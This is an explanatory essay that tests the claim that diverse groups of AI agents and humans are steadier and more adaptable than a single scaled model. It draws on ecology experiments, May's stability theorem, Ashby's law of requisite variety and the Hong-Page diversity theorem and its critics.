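# Are diverse groups of AI agents and humans more stable and adaptable than a single system?

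## What does the claim say, and what counts as a diverse or a monolithic system?

Complexity science studies systems whose many parts interact and adapt to one another, such as ecosystems, economies, cities, and brains. Its researchers have long held that differences among the parts help such a system last. In recent years, several writers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence. They think a group of differing AI systems, or of AI systems and people, will do better over time than one very capable system working alone, even if the single system gets more done at the start.

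That view combines four claims: diverse systems are more stable, they adapt better, they are more creative in the long run, and these benefits may come with lower output in the short run. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

A *diverse system* has parts that respond differently to the same problem or shock. A *monolithic system* has a single decision-maker, or many copies of one, so all its parts respond alike. When a whole population of users or organisations relies on the same or nearly the same AI model, the usual term is *monoculture*, which comes from farming.

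### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Stability covers small variation in output, few total failures, and quick recovery after a shock. A system can have some of these without the others. For example, it may produce steady, mediocre work for months and then stop altogether when one component breaks. An experimenter can measure the first two by repeating a task many times, recording the spread of the results, and counting the runs that yield nothing usable. To measure recovery, the experimenter can remove a component or feed in false information and time how long the system takes to recover.

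Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan who works on complexity, distinguished stability from robustness on The Inequality Podcast (2025). He said economists think of stability as a ball at the bottom of a basin, which rolls back after being pushed up the side. A complex system does not return to the same place after a disturbance, so Page asks about its robustness, meaning whether it keeps working after it loses a species or an outside condition changes. For AI systems, whether they work again is the more useful test, since few people would mind if a repaired team divided its work differently.

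Adaptability is how well a system responds to a lasting change, such as new rules introduced halfway through a task. It can be measured by how much of its earlier performance the system regains, how fast, and whether it ends up better than before. Long-run creativity is harder to measure. Judges can rate whether ideas are new and useful, and researchers can count how many distinct ideas a group produces, but they have to do so over many rounds, because a group that produces thirty ideas in its first session may only repeat them in its tenth. Short-term productivity is output or accuracy under present conditions for a given amount of computation, money or working time.

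### Ten code reviewers

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, defines an agent as a process that uses observations, internal states, computation and resources to choose and take actions in pursuit of goals. This definition covers humans too. An *AI agent* today usually consists of a large language model with instructions, memory and tools. The underlying trained model is called the *base model*. Several agents can run on the same base model, so the number of agents can be a misleading measure of a system's diversity.

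Suppose a company wants ten reviewers to check a change to its payment software. It could use ten copies of one model with the same instructions, or give each copy a different persona, such as security auditor or database specialist. It could also use ten models from different developers, or five models and five people. These teams differ in what they are likely to miss. If the single model never learned that a date library mishandles leap years, all ten identical copies will approve code that relies on it. Copies with personas will attend to different parts of the code and may catch more errors, but they will still lack that fact. One of the ten developers' models may have learned it, unless all ten learned from the same public code. In the mixed team, one of the people may remember the last outage, which nobody wrote down.

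Suppose each of ten reviewers misses one fault in five. If their misses are fully independent, the chance that all ten overlook a given fault is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten always miss the same faults, the chance stays at one in five, and nine of the reviewers add nothing. Real teams fall somewhere between, depending on their *error correlation*, which is how much more often two parts are wrong on the same cases than chance would predict.

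Copies help a little, because their random errors differ and a vote can cancel them. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that in *homogeneous* teams, whose agents share a model, a prompt and a configuration, accuracy under voting rose with the first few agents, but the gain from each further agent then fell rapidly towards zero. The paper's explanation is that performance depends on the number of independent, non-redundant lines of reasoning, which may be far smaller than the number of agents. In *heterogeneous* teams, the agents differ in model, tools, evidence or instructions.

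Agents can differ at several levels:

| Level | Example | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The same model answers the same prompt twice | All its knowledge, gaps and instructions |
| Instructions | One agent looks for security holes, another for slow queries | The base model |
| Tools and evidence | One agent runs the tests, another reads the error logs | Often the base model, and so its way of reading what they find |
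| Training data | One model learned mainly from legal texts, another from biology | Perhaps the architecture and training method |
| Architecture | A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works beside a state space model, which processes text differently | Perhaps the training data |
| Developer | Models come from rival companies | Probably much public text and many methods |
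| Human or machine | A programmer works beside a model | Some of the written sources both learned from |

A lower row in the table usually, but not always, means a deeper difference. Models from two rival companies are close to being copies if they fail on the same cases. Two agents on one base model may also respond quite differently if only one of them can see the error logs. Whether a system is diverse therefore depends on how it behaves, so listing or counting its parts is not enough to tell. Hyland and colleagues warn of the "de facto monolith", a modular system in which one part has enough capability, information and power to dictate what the rest do. Nine varied reviewers whose lead agent rewrites every verdict would fit that description.

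### Where the claim comes from

John Holland, the computer scientist known for genetic algorithms, made diversity one of the basic features of complex adaptive systems in his book *Hidden Order* (1995). According to a secondary account, You On AI Field Guide's *Diversity (Complex Adaptive Systems)*, he drew on population genetics, ecology and his own algorithms, which breed candidate solutions to a problem and perform well only while the candidates stay varied. Selection cannot work without variation. Page, on The Inequality Podcast, counts diversity as one of four pillars of complexity theory, along with networks, adaptation and interdependence.

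The trade-off over time appears in management writing. In *Taming Complexity* (2020), Reeves, Levin and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation made of many very different parts has obvious drawbacks, such as being hard for people to understand, but argue that it has critical benefits in dynamic and uncertain environments. On their account, a firm in a calm and predictable market would have less reason to accept the drawbacks.

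The political form of the argument owes much to Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. He and six others wrote *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a Harvard discussion paper that objects to three commitments they find in the leading laboratories: competition with human abilities, autonomy from human input, and the centralisation of money and decisions in a small group of engineers. Part of their argument is that central planners, from the Soviet Union onwards, could not perceive all the details on the ground and so over-optimised narrow criteria, with disastrous results. They expect the same of a single autonomous system. They also argue that although one general machine can in theory compute whatever any other can, given unlimited time, different structures may be vastly more effective at different tasks in finite time.

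Instead of a single general intelligence, Siddarth and colleagues want technology that complements existing human systems, widens participation and develops along many paths at once, "an ecology rather than an eschatology". Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's platforms for online deliberation. They concede that they have no empirical measure of the combined value of such approaches, because no research programme has tried to measure it. Much of the paper is about who holds power, so ten different models controlled by one company would achieve very little of what Siddarth and colleagues want, even though the models might well form a diverse system in the technical sense.

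Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, gives a statistical argument for diversity. The classic case for majority voting assumes that voters' errors are independent. In practice, people belong to groups whose members share biases, so agreement among groups that are unlikely to err together deserves more trust than the same number of votes from one group. He applies the same reasoning to attacks on computer networks. An infection that spreads along the links between machines will often bring down a cluster of closely linked machines, but rarely many distant clusters at once. A system that requires agreement across clusters is therefore harder to subvert than one that only counts machines. Weyl also lists objections, and takes most seriously the worry that such arrangements may be too complicated for people to understand and accept.

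Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, tie this politics to complexity science in their book *Plurality*. Its chapter *Living in a ⿻ World* says that complex systems can range from rigid order to chaos, with life-like, developing behaviour in a narrow zone between the two, the "edge of chaos". If this is right, a system can have too much difference as well as too little. The closest the chapter comes to evidence is studies of science, in which decentralised communities of mostly independent teams tended to produce more reliable findings than centralised ones that collaborated repeatedly and used few methods. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a November 2025 talk in which Weyl said that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent, and that digital systems cut off from people become dangerous because they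 lack the feedback that would keep them in balance.

### Many, not one

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, state the claim most directly for AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They observe that developers build single models, benchmarks rank single models, and forecasters wait for *the* first artificial general intelligence. They expect deep discoveries to come from diverse teams of AI agents instead, and they name three benefits.

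One expected benefit of diversity is a broader search, because agents with different methods explore more of the possible solutions, and one can carry on where another gets stuck. This argument relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse groups outperform groups of experts under certain conditions. A second expected benefit is that a diverse group keeps exploring for longer. For decades most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and one influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept the bacterial hypothesis alive until it proved correct. The third is a division of labour, since a community can include both researchers who stay close to the evidence, who will miss wild ideas that turn out to be right, and researchers who chase wild ideas, who will usually be wrong.

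These benefits concern discovery, so they are relevant to the claim about creativity, to some degree to adaptability, and hardly at all to stability. The evidence comes from formal models and the history of science. History has no control group, so we can't know how long a more uniform medical profession would have taken to answer the ulcer question in the twentieth century.

Singer and Garzino Demo are strict about what counts as "many". They exclude the *mixture of experts* design used in many current models, in which a routing mechanism sends each piece of input to a few of the model's sub-networks. They do so because the sub-networks train together towards one objective and share a backbone, so they end up with the same blind spots, and because they divide up the work without collaborating on it. Asking one model to criticise its own answer does not qualify either. The criticism comes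 from the same probability distribution that produced the mistake, so if the training data lacked some chemical interaction, the criticism will generally miss it too.

This is in tension with another part of their paper. They sort differences among agents into stochasticity (random sampling), perspective (personas and prompts) and constitution (training data and architecture), and they hold that differences of perspective can provide the benefits of diversity with only one underlying model. But a persona draws on the same training as a self-critic. The two positions are compatible only if the problem in a given case is what the model attends to, which a prompt can change, rather than what it has learned, which a prompt cannot. For the ten code reviewers, which of these applies would depend on the fault.

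The authors also disagree about the fourth claim. Singer and Garzino Demo think that AI teams avoid the friction that slows diverse human groups and add only "manageable, often negligible" computational overhead. Hyland and colleagues, who also favour systems of many agents, accept less general capability per unit of computation in exchange for a safer design.

### The case for one scaled model

The strongest counterargument is the success of scaling. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and computation. They gave developers a method for improving models, and it worked. Singer and Garzino Demo do not doubt its success, and Hyland and colleagues call scaling "the defining success story of modern AI". In 2021, *How AI Fails Us* could still describe the pursuit of general, human-level systems as unproductive, but that part of its argument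 is now hard to defend.

A single strong model can also imitate a team by sampling many answers, trying several approaches in turn or playing every role itself. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared teams that share one base model with a single model that plays all the roles in one long conversation. The single model matched or slightly outperformed the teams at substantially lower cost, partly because it could reuse earlier computation. According to the paper, one model cannot reproduce true heterogeneity, although in a small pilot it matched even a workflow of mixed models.

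There is a theoretical reason to expect such results. Suppose one agent reads a long file *C* and passes a summary *M* to another agent, which must find the answer *Y*. If *M* depends on nothing but *C*, then by the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory,

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where *I* stands for the information that one quantity carries about another. The summary can lose information about the answer and cannot add any. From this Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent uses information more efficiently, provided that the budget for reasoning is fixed and the agent makes perfect use of everything in front of it. Teams become competitive when a single agent loses track of its material, or when the team spends more. The inequality also leaves a gap that matters a good deal for diverse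 systems. It limits what the second agent can learn *from the summary*. If that agent has different training, or evidence of its own, it brings information that was never in the file.

### Two fair tests

Many reported victories for teams come from weak comparisons, and two rules guard against them. One is the *best-member standard*, which requires a group to beat its strongest member working alone. Suppose that among five reviewers one finds 90 of 100 planted faults and the other four find 70 each. If the team together finds 82, it has found eight more than the members' average of 74 but eight fewer than its best member found alone. The experimenter should pick the best member on earlier problems, because a member chosen after the results are in may have scored highest by luck.

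*Matched compute* means both sides may use the same amount of computation. Ten agents that each read the code once use roughly ten times as much as one agent reading it once, so the single agent should get ten readings, or more time to reason. For groups that include people, the nearest equivalent is the same amount of money or hours. Equal computing budgets are hard to enforce. Tran and Kiela found that controlling a model's reasoning budget through a commercial interface introduced distortions, particularly with Google's Gemini 2.5. They also found that these distortions, along with flaws in standard benchmarks, can inflate the apparent gains of teams.

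Testing the long-run claims also requires a long enough trial. A trial that ends before anything goes wrong can measure productivity and very little else. If the trial continues through a shock, the comparison should include whatever the single system's owners spend on repairing, retraining or replacing it. It should also include the expense of keeping members that the diverse system turned out not to need, for every month it kept them.

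## Why would differences among the parts steady the whole?

The simplest reason is that when several quantities rise and fall at different times, the rises partly cancel the falls in their total. Investors rely on this when they hold shares in many companies, and ecologists use it to explain why a meadow of mixed species can yield a steadier crop than one with a single grass. But the cancelling depends on conditions that are easy to overlook, and a famous theorem from ecology seems to imply that diversity has the opposite effect.

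### Averaging

Suppose a company asks ten AI agents to forecast how many card payments will fail tomorrow, and plans its staffing on the average of their answers. Each forecast has some error. Let s² be the variance of each agent's error, a measure of how widely it scatters. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. To get the variance of the average of n forecasts, add the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each of size rs², and divide by n²:

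Var(mean) = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the company adds agents, but the term r doesn't change. If s² = 1 and the errors are unrelated, ten agents reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1. If r = 0.5, ten agents reduce it only to 0.55, a hundred reduce it to 0.505, and no number of agents can reduce it below 0.5.

The same formula gives the *effective number*, the number of fully independent forecasts that would do as well as the correlated ones at hand. The average of m independent forecasts has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above gives

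m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For ten agents with r = 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. It cannot exceed 1/r, however many agents the company adds.

| Correlation r | Variance of the average, 10 agents | Lowest possible variance | Effective number, 10 agents | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
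| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The statistical case for diversity is that the company would gain more by replacing its ten agents with ten whose errors correlate at 0.1 than by adding thousands of the old kind. Errors can even correlate negatively, so that one agent tends to guess high when another guesses low, and the average is then steadier than if the errors were independent. In a large group, the negative correlation shared by all pairs can only be slight. Among ten agents, the lowest it can be is −1/9.

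The formula describes the scatter in the agents' errors, not their bias. If all ten agents learned from data that contained no holiday sales, and each forecasts 40 failures too few, the average will also be 40 too few. The formula also assumes that the agents are equally good. If two agents have unrelated errors, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9, their plain average has variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, much worse than the better agent alone. If the company knows how reliable each agent is and gives the better one 90% of the weight, the variance is 0.9, slightly better than that agent alone. A company that adds weak agents for the sake of diversity can therefore easily fail the best-member standard.

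### Spare parts that respond differently

The total weight of plants that grow in a year is often the quantity that matters in a meadow. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut, Connolly and He, 2012) shows that the stability of such a total depends on how closely the species' populations rise and fall together and on how stable the average species is. These correspond to r and s² in the formula above.

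The *insurance hypothesis* applies this reasoning to a changing environment. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, Yachi and Loreau (1999) argued that having more species makes it more likely that some will keep functioning when others fail. In their model, diversity both reduces the swings in output over time (a buffering effect) and raises its average (a performance-enhancing effect).

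An example with two grasses shows how these differ. One grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. If wet and dry years alternate, a field of either grass alone averages 7 tonnes but swings between 4 and 10. A field that is always half one and half the other yields 7 tonnes every year, which is buffering. If whichever grass suits the weather quickly spreads over most of the field, the yield rises towards 10 tonnes in both kinds of year, so the average goes up too. This second benefit needs some process that gives more ground to the grass that is doing well.

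Neither benefit would appear if both grasses did badly in dry years. Ecologists therefore separate what a species does for the ecosystem from how it reacts to change. In *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, Elmqvist and colleagues (2003) used the term *response diversity* for differences in how species that do the same job react to change. They considered it particularly important for how an ecosystem renews and reorganises itself after a change, which here counts as adaptability as well as stability.

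Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Diversity is essential for resilience to thrive* gives coral reefs as an example. Several kinds of grazing fish keep algae off the coral, so if overfishing removes one kind, the others can continue the work. This protection would disappear if the same nets caught all of them. A company that keeps three AI models as backups for one another has a similar weakness if it reaches all three through one cloud provider. A single outage may make all three unavailable, even if they usually give very different answers. The Centre also warns that backup parts with overly similar responses can weaken a system, as when an organisation has too many overlapping management bodies, which raise costs, compete for power and issue conflicting rules.

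### Ten years at Cedar Creek

The best-known field test of these ideas took place on a seven-hectare site at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) reported on 168 plots, each nine metres square. The researchers randomly assigned each plot 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species, drawn at random from a set of 18. They sowed the plots in 1994 and 1995, weeded them three or four times a year, and burned them each spring. Every August from 1996 to 2005, they cut, dried and weighed strips of vegetation. The disturbances came from the weather, as growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over those years.

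Tilman and colleagues defined a plot's stability as its mean yield divided by the standard deviation of its yield, after removing any long-term trend. By this measure, plots with 16 species were on average about 70% more stable than plots with one. Each individual species, however, was less stable from year to year the more species its plot contained.

The data suggest how a whole plot could become more stable while each species in it became less stable. Among these plants, the variance of a species' yield grew with its average yield raised to the power 1.6. If 16 species share a plot's yield evenly, each species' variance falls by a factor of 16 to the power 1.6, or about 84. If they also fluctuate independently, the 16 variances add up to about 19% of the variance that one species would have if it filled the plot alone. But a species' standard deviation shrinks more slowly than its mean,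 so each species fluctuates more relative to its average yield. A species reduced to a sixteenth of its former yield would be about 43% less stable. In the real plots, the species had unequal shares and did not fluctuate independently, which is probably one reason the measured gain in stability for the whole plot was smaller than calculated.

This statistical averaging, which ecologists call the *portfolio effect*, was one of two causes that Tilman and colleagues identified. The other was *overyielding*, which means that mixed plots grew more. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had 180% more plant matter than plots with one. When stability is defined as the mean divided by the spread, a higher mean raises it. The researchers also looked for a third cause, in which one species systematically gains what another loses, but found no evidence of it.

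Results differed slightly in BIODEPTH, a network of European grassland experiments. Hector and colleagues (2010), in *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity*, found that two-species plots were steadier when the two populations fluctuated out of step, and that overyielding also helped steady them. They found no evidence that the insurance effect raised average output over time, so these grasslands support the buffering half of Yachi and Loreau's prediction better than the performance-enhancing half.

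At Cedar Creek, the link between species number and stability was stronger in the second five years than in the first. By contrast, Tilman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an eight-week drought destroyed the same proportion of plant matter regardless of the number of species. A researcher who stopped after eight weeks would have concluded that diversity did not affect proportional losses.

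The experiment falls short of the standard for a fair test of AI teams because it compared mixed plots with the average single-species plot, not the best one. Loreau (2010), in *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems*, describes a long, related dispute. Critics of such experiments said that a plot with many species might grow more only because it was more likely to include one very productive species. Ecologists later developed a method for separating this effect from *complementarity*, where species use resources in different ways or help one another grow. Across many experiments, complementarity accounted for most of the gain in yield, and it tended to increase over time. This answers much of the criticism, but a mixture that gains from complementarity can still yield less than the best single species.

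### As many responses as disturbances

Averaging explains steadiness in systems whose parts simply vary. Many systems also correct disturbances, as a thermostat or a repair crew does, and for these there is a second argument for variety. W. Ross Ashby called it the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He treated regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator picks a response, and a table gives the outcome.

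Imagine that the operator of a payment service can respond to a fault in only two ways:

| Fault | Outcome of a restart | Outcome of undoing the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Normal service | Slow service |
| Faulty update | Slow service | Normal service |
| Full disk | No service | Lost payments |
| Expired certificate | Lost payments | No service |

In this table, no response gives the same outcome for two different faults. Each response can therefore produce normal service for one fault at most, and two responses can produce it for two faults at most. Whatever the operator does, four faults and two responses will lead to at least 4/2 = 2 different outcomes. Ashby's own example had nine disturbances and three moves, so at least three outcomes remained. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the rule is

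V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

To keep service normal through all four faults, the operator needs at least four responses. Ashby's summary was that "only variety can destroy variety".

He added that a regulator needs information about which disturbance has occurred, so its power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry messages about the world. He concluded that a dictator's power to regulate a country amounts to "just 1 man-power", and presented this as an exact statement to be tested in the future. Siddarth and colleagues similarly argue that central planners could not perceive enough detail.

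The law is weaker than its name suggests. It is a theorem about what can be arranged in a table, and Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment". *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it a limited tautology that ignores many contrary phenomena and may lead designers to miss other ways of controlling a system. One such way is buffering. If the table gives the same acceptable outcome for many faults, the operator can ignore the differences between those faults, and the lower bound on the number of outcomes falls. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poison with only two actions, moving about more or less. These are normally enough, even though its surroundings vary in many ways.

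The law also concerns the number of responses, not the number of parts. Ten copies of one agent with one tool have no more responses than a single copy, while one capable agent with ten tools may have many. A team gains from the law only if its members know or do things that the single system cannot, and if the team can tell which members to call on.

### When the links do damage

Ashby also contributed to the main argument on the other side. In 1970 he and a colleague ran computer experiments on small random systems and found that adding connections could suddenly make them unstable. The theoretical ecologist Robert May proved a general version in 1972. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, restate it with three symbols. *S* is the number of species, or parts. *C* is the connectance, the probability that any pair of parts interacts. *σ* is the standard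 deviation of the interaction strengths, which average zero and are as likely to be positive as negative.

In the model, each part would return to its usual level if left alone, at a rate set to 1. The question is whether the connected system returns to equilibrium after a small push. A square table of numbers, the *community matrix*, lists the effect of every part on every other. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or fade. A pattern fades if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative, and the system is stable only if all of them fade. For a large random system, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). Once the radius exceeds 1, the disc crosses zero and some disturbance grows. The system is therefore almost surely stable if

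σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1.

When σ = 0.3 and C = 0.4, the quantity for 25 parts is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so the system is probably stable. For 50 parts it is 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, so the system is almost surely unstable. The threshold lies between 27 and 28 parts, although it is sharp only in very large systems. To make 50 parts stable, a designer would have to cut either the connectance from 0.4 or the interaction strength from 0.3 to below about 0.22.

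May's theorem and the Cedar Creek result can both be true because they concern different kinds of stability. The Cedar Creek researchers measured the total mass of the plants, while May asked whether every species returns to its former level. Suppose a plot holds 60 kilograms of one grass and 40 of another, and after a drought it holds 30 and 70. The total is unchanged, so the plot is stable in the first sense, but it is not stable in the second because the amount of each grass has changed. Tilman and colleagues note that the decline in single-species stability at Cedar Creek fits this picture, because models of competition between species predict a steadier total and less steady individual species.

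If interactions in a large system drive many parts to collapse together, the total collapses too. The averaging formula takes r as given, but interactions can change it. Suppose two agents make forecasts with unrelated errors of variance 1. The error of their average has variance 0.5. If the second agent instead copies the first one's forecast, r becomes 1 and the variance rises to 1.

May's threshold applies to copies too, since ten interacting copies of a model add as much to *S* as ten different models do. The remedy is therefore to change the links, and May pointed to one way to do this. Among systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links, essentially none were stable when the links were spread at random. When the same number of links ran only within three separate groups of four species, about 35% of the systems were stable.

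Completely separate groups cannot replace one another's losses. In *Biodiversity as spatial insurance in heterogeneous landscapes*, Loreau, Mouquet and Gonzalez (2003) modelled a landscape of local ecosystems with species moving between them, and found that diversity gave the most insurance when the amount of movement was intermediate.

### The kind of interaction

The kind of link matters as much as the number. Allesina and Tang worked out May's threshold again for species that affect each other in particular ways. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, they calculated the size at which a system fails the criterion:

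| Interactions | Number of species at which the system fails the criterion |
|---|---|
| Competition and mutual benefit, mixed equally | 15 |
| Random | 41 |
| Predator and prey | 303 |

The intuition behind these numbers is feedback. If prey multiply, predators multiply too and eat more prey, which reduces the prey again. When two species benefit each other, a rise in one raises the other, which raises the first again. Competition also reinforces a change, because a species that increases weakens its rival and so increases further. Allesina and Tang found that only predator–prey systems could in principle be of any size and still be stable, as long as predator and prey affected each other strongly enough.

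They also found, unexpectedly, that a predator–prey system was less likely to be stable when it was arranged as a realistic food web or when a large share of its interactions were weak. Real food webs have both features and persist, and the researchers suggest this may be because the two features offset each other. Their method describes only small disturbances around an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that ecologists believe real ecosystems operate far from any steady state.

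*Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* (Kunze, Petchey and colleagues, 2025) examines large disturbances in communities whose species interact. The researchers simulated 14,175 communities of ten competing species, lowering the temperature from 22 °C to 15 °C for 50 time steps and then restoring it. They varied the species' average cold tolerance, how much that tolerance differed among species, and how strongly the species competed. They then compared the results with data from 134 experiments that exposed real communities to a single shock.

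The species' average response consistently determined how stable the community was. Differences among their responses were related to stability only when the species did not interact. A single shock usually harms most species, so a community did best when all its members resisted strongly or recovered fast, and being alike was no disadvantage. Kunze and colleagues contrast this with fluctuating conditions, where differences among responses increase stability.

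The insurance hypothesis needs a serious qualification. If a company expects one known kind of shock, such as a power cut, it should make every part able to survive one. Diversity is worth more when shocks keep coming and differ in kind, because no one type of part is best against all of them.

### From meadows to AI agents

Plants can be added up by weight, so a kilogram of clover replaces a kilogram of grass and nobody has to judge which plant is right. The work of AI agents can be combined in a similar way when a company averages their forecasts, takes a vote among them, or keeps one agent as a spare for another.

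When agents work in a chain and every step must succeed, agents that fail on different cases make the whole less reliable, unless they also check one another's work. If ten agents each get their step right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. If all ten failed on the same cases, it would succeed 95% of the time.

Even when the agents' contributions can be added together, their differences steady the total only if their responses stay different during a shock. An experimenter who measures r, the correlation between those responses, on ordinary questions may miss a shared weakness that appears only when the questions change.

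In a dry year, drought-tolerant grass spreads through a meadow by itself, but an AI team needs a person or a rule to shift work to the agents that are now doing well. This requires feedback about which agents were right. Without it, the team may get the buffering effect, but it has no obvious way to get the performance-enhancing one.

The links among the agents should mostly correct errors, not amplify them. A reviewer who rejects more code when more of it is faulty acts somewhat like a predator. Two agents that each become more confident because the other agrees are more like species that benefit each other, and a false statement can cascade through a group of such agents. The comparison is loose, because May's theorem assumes an equilibrium and fixed interaction strengths. Agents rewriting a document together have no obvious equilibrium, and there is no standard way to measure σ from their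 messages. The theorem gives designers a reason to limit the number and strength of links, but they can't use it to determine how many agents are too many.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the diversity. The mixtures at Cedar Creek lasted because the researchers weeded them for ten years. *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy* (Walker and colleagues, 2023) argues that in fields such as public health, transport and food production, people can no longer take response diversity for granted and must design and manage it. A company with ten agents would have to keep paying for, updating and testing the ones that rarely give the best answer in a normal month.

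## Can a diverse group solve problems better than its best member?

Supporters of diversity expect it to help groups find better answers, as well as make them steadier. They most often cite a computer simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants and must choose between 20 high scorers and 20 people picked at random. They described conditions under which the random 20 make the better team, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

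### Agents on a ring

The simulation replaces the applicants with simple search programs, called agents. Two thousand points lie in a circle, and each is a possible answer to a problem, with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has a list of three different step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. It cycles through the list, checks the point that many places ahead, and moves there if the value is higher. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value.

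Suppose this agent starts at point 100, which is worth 62. Point 103 is worth 40, so the agent stays where it is. Point 107 is worth 81, so it moves there. If points 110, 114 and 119 are all worth less than 81, the agent is stuck. A second agent, with steps 2, 5 and 9, takes over at point 107, finds that point 109 is worth 93 and moves there. The agents take turns until none of them can improve on the current point.

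With steps from 1 to 12 there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. Hong and Page scored each one by the average value at which it stopped, over all 2,000 starting points. In a representative run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents reached 93.2 as a team, and ten random agents reached 94.7. The averages over 50 trials were similar:

| Team | Ten or twenty best agents | Same number of random agents |
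|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Agents never move to a lower point, so a team's final value is the highest it has checked. The top scorers on a given ring tend to share step sizes, so they keep checking the same few points. The random agents' step sizes vary more, so they check more of the ring before they get stuck.

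Both teams easily beat their best member, but the simulation lets a team use more compute than a lone agent. A lone agent has to stop when its three steps fail, while a team can keep searching and needs to check roughly a dozen points just to confirm that it is stuck. The highest of m random values between 0 and 100 averages 100m/(m + 1), so a single program that picked 18 points at random and kept the best would average 94.7, about the same as the random team. On a problem with no pattern, a single searcher that is allowed to keep looking does about as well as ten different ones.

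### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It requires that a team can get stuck only where every member is stuck, and it makes four assumptions about the agents:

- From any starting point, an agent ends up somewhere at least as good, and gains nothing from a second try.
- No agent finds the best answer from every starting point.
- At every answer except the best one, at least one agent would move on.
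- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are a group size N₁ and a larger pool size N such that N₁ agents drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best agents from a pool of N.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four answers and three agents. Each row shows where an agent ends up from a given start:

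| Start | Value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Agent 1 has the highest average, 0.75. If a company draws a large team at random, with repeats allowed, the team will almost certainly contain agents 1 and 2. Together they always reach d, so the team scores 1. From a, agent 1 moves to b, agent 2 moves to c, and agent 1 moves to d. If the company instead draws a much larger pool and keeps only the top scorers, it gets a team of copies of agent 1. They all get stuck at b, so the team scores 0.75, no better than agent 1 alone.

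Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is "little more than a straightforward restatement of its hypotheses". The assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together find the best answer and that copies of one agent sometimes fail. A large enough random team contains every kind of agent, so it must beat a team of copies. Her illustration has six kinds of agent, and fifty random draws compete with the best fifty of 10,000 draws. Page had applied the theorem to hiring in his book *The Difference*, but Thompson concluded that it has no bearing on hiring because an employer cannot hire fifty people from six applicants.

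Thompson also found a gap in the proof. If two answers have the same value, agents may move back and forth between them without improving, and the team never reaches the best answer. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that no two answers tie. The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. If agents can't reach the highest point on the ring from the second-highest, they all get stuck at the second-highest. With 2,000 points and steps of at most 20, this happens on about 99% of random rings.

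Page replied in 2015, and the missing assumption was easy to add. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thought she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. Hong and Page had already acknowledged that the members of the top team are exact copies of one another only because they had simplified the theorem to a finite set of answers. They wrote that in the general version the members are merely similar.

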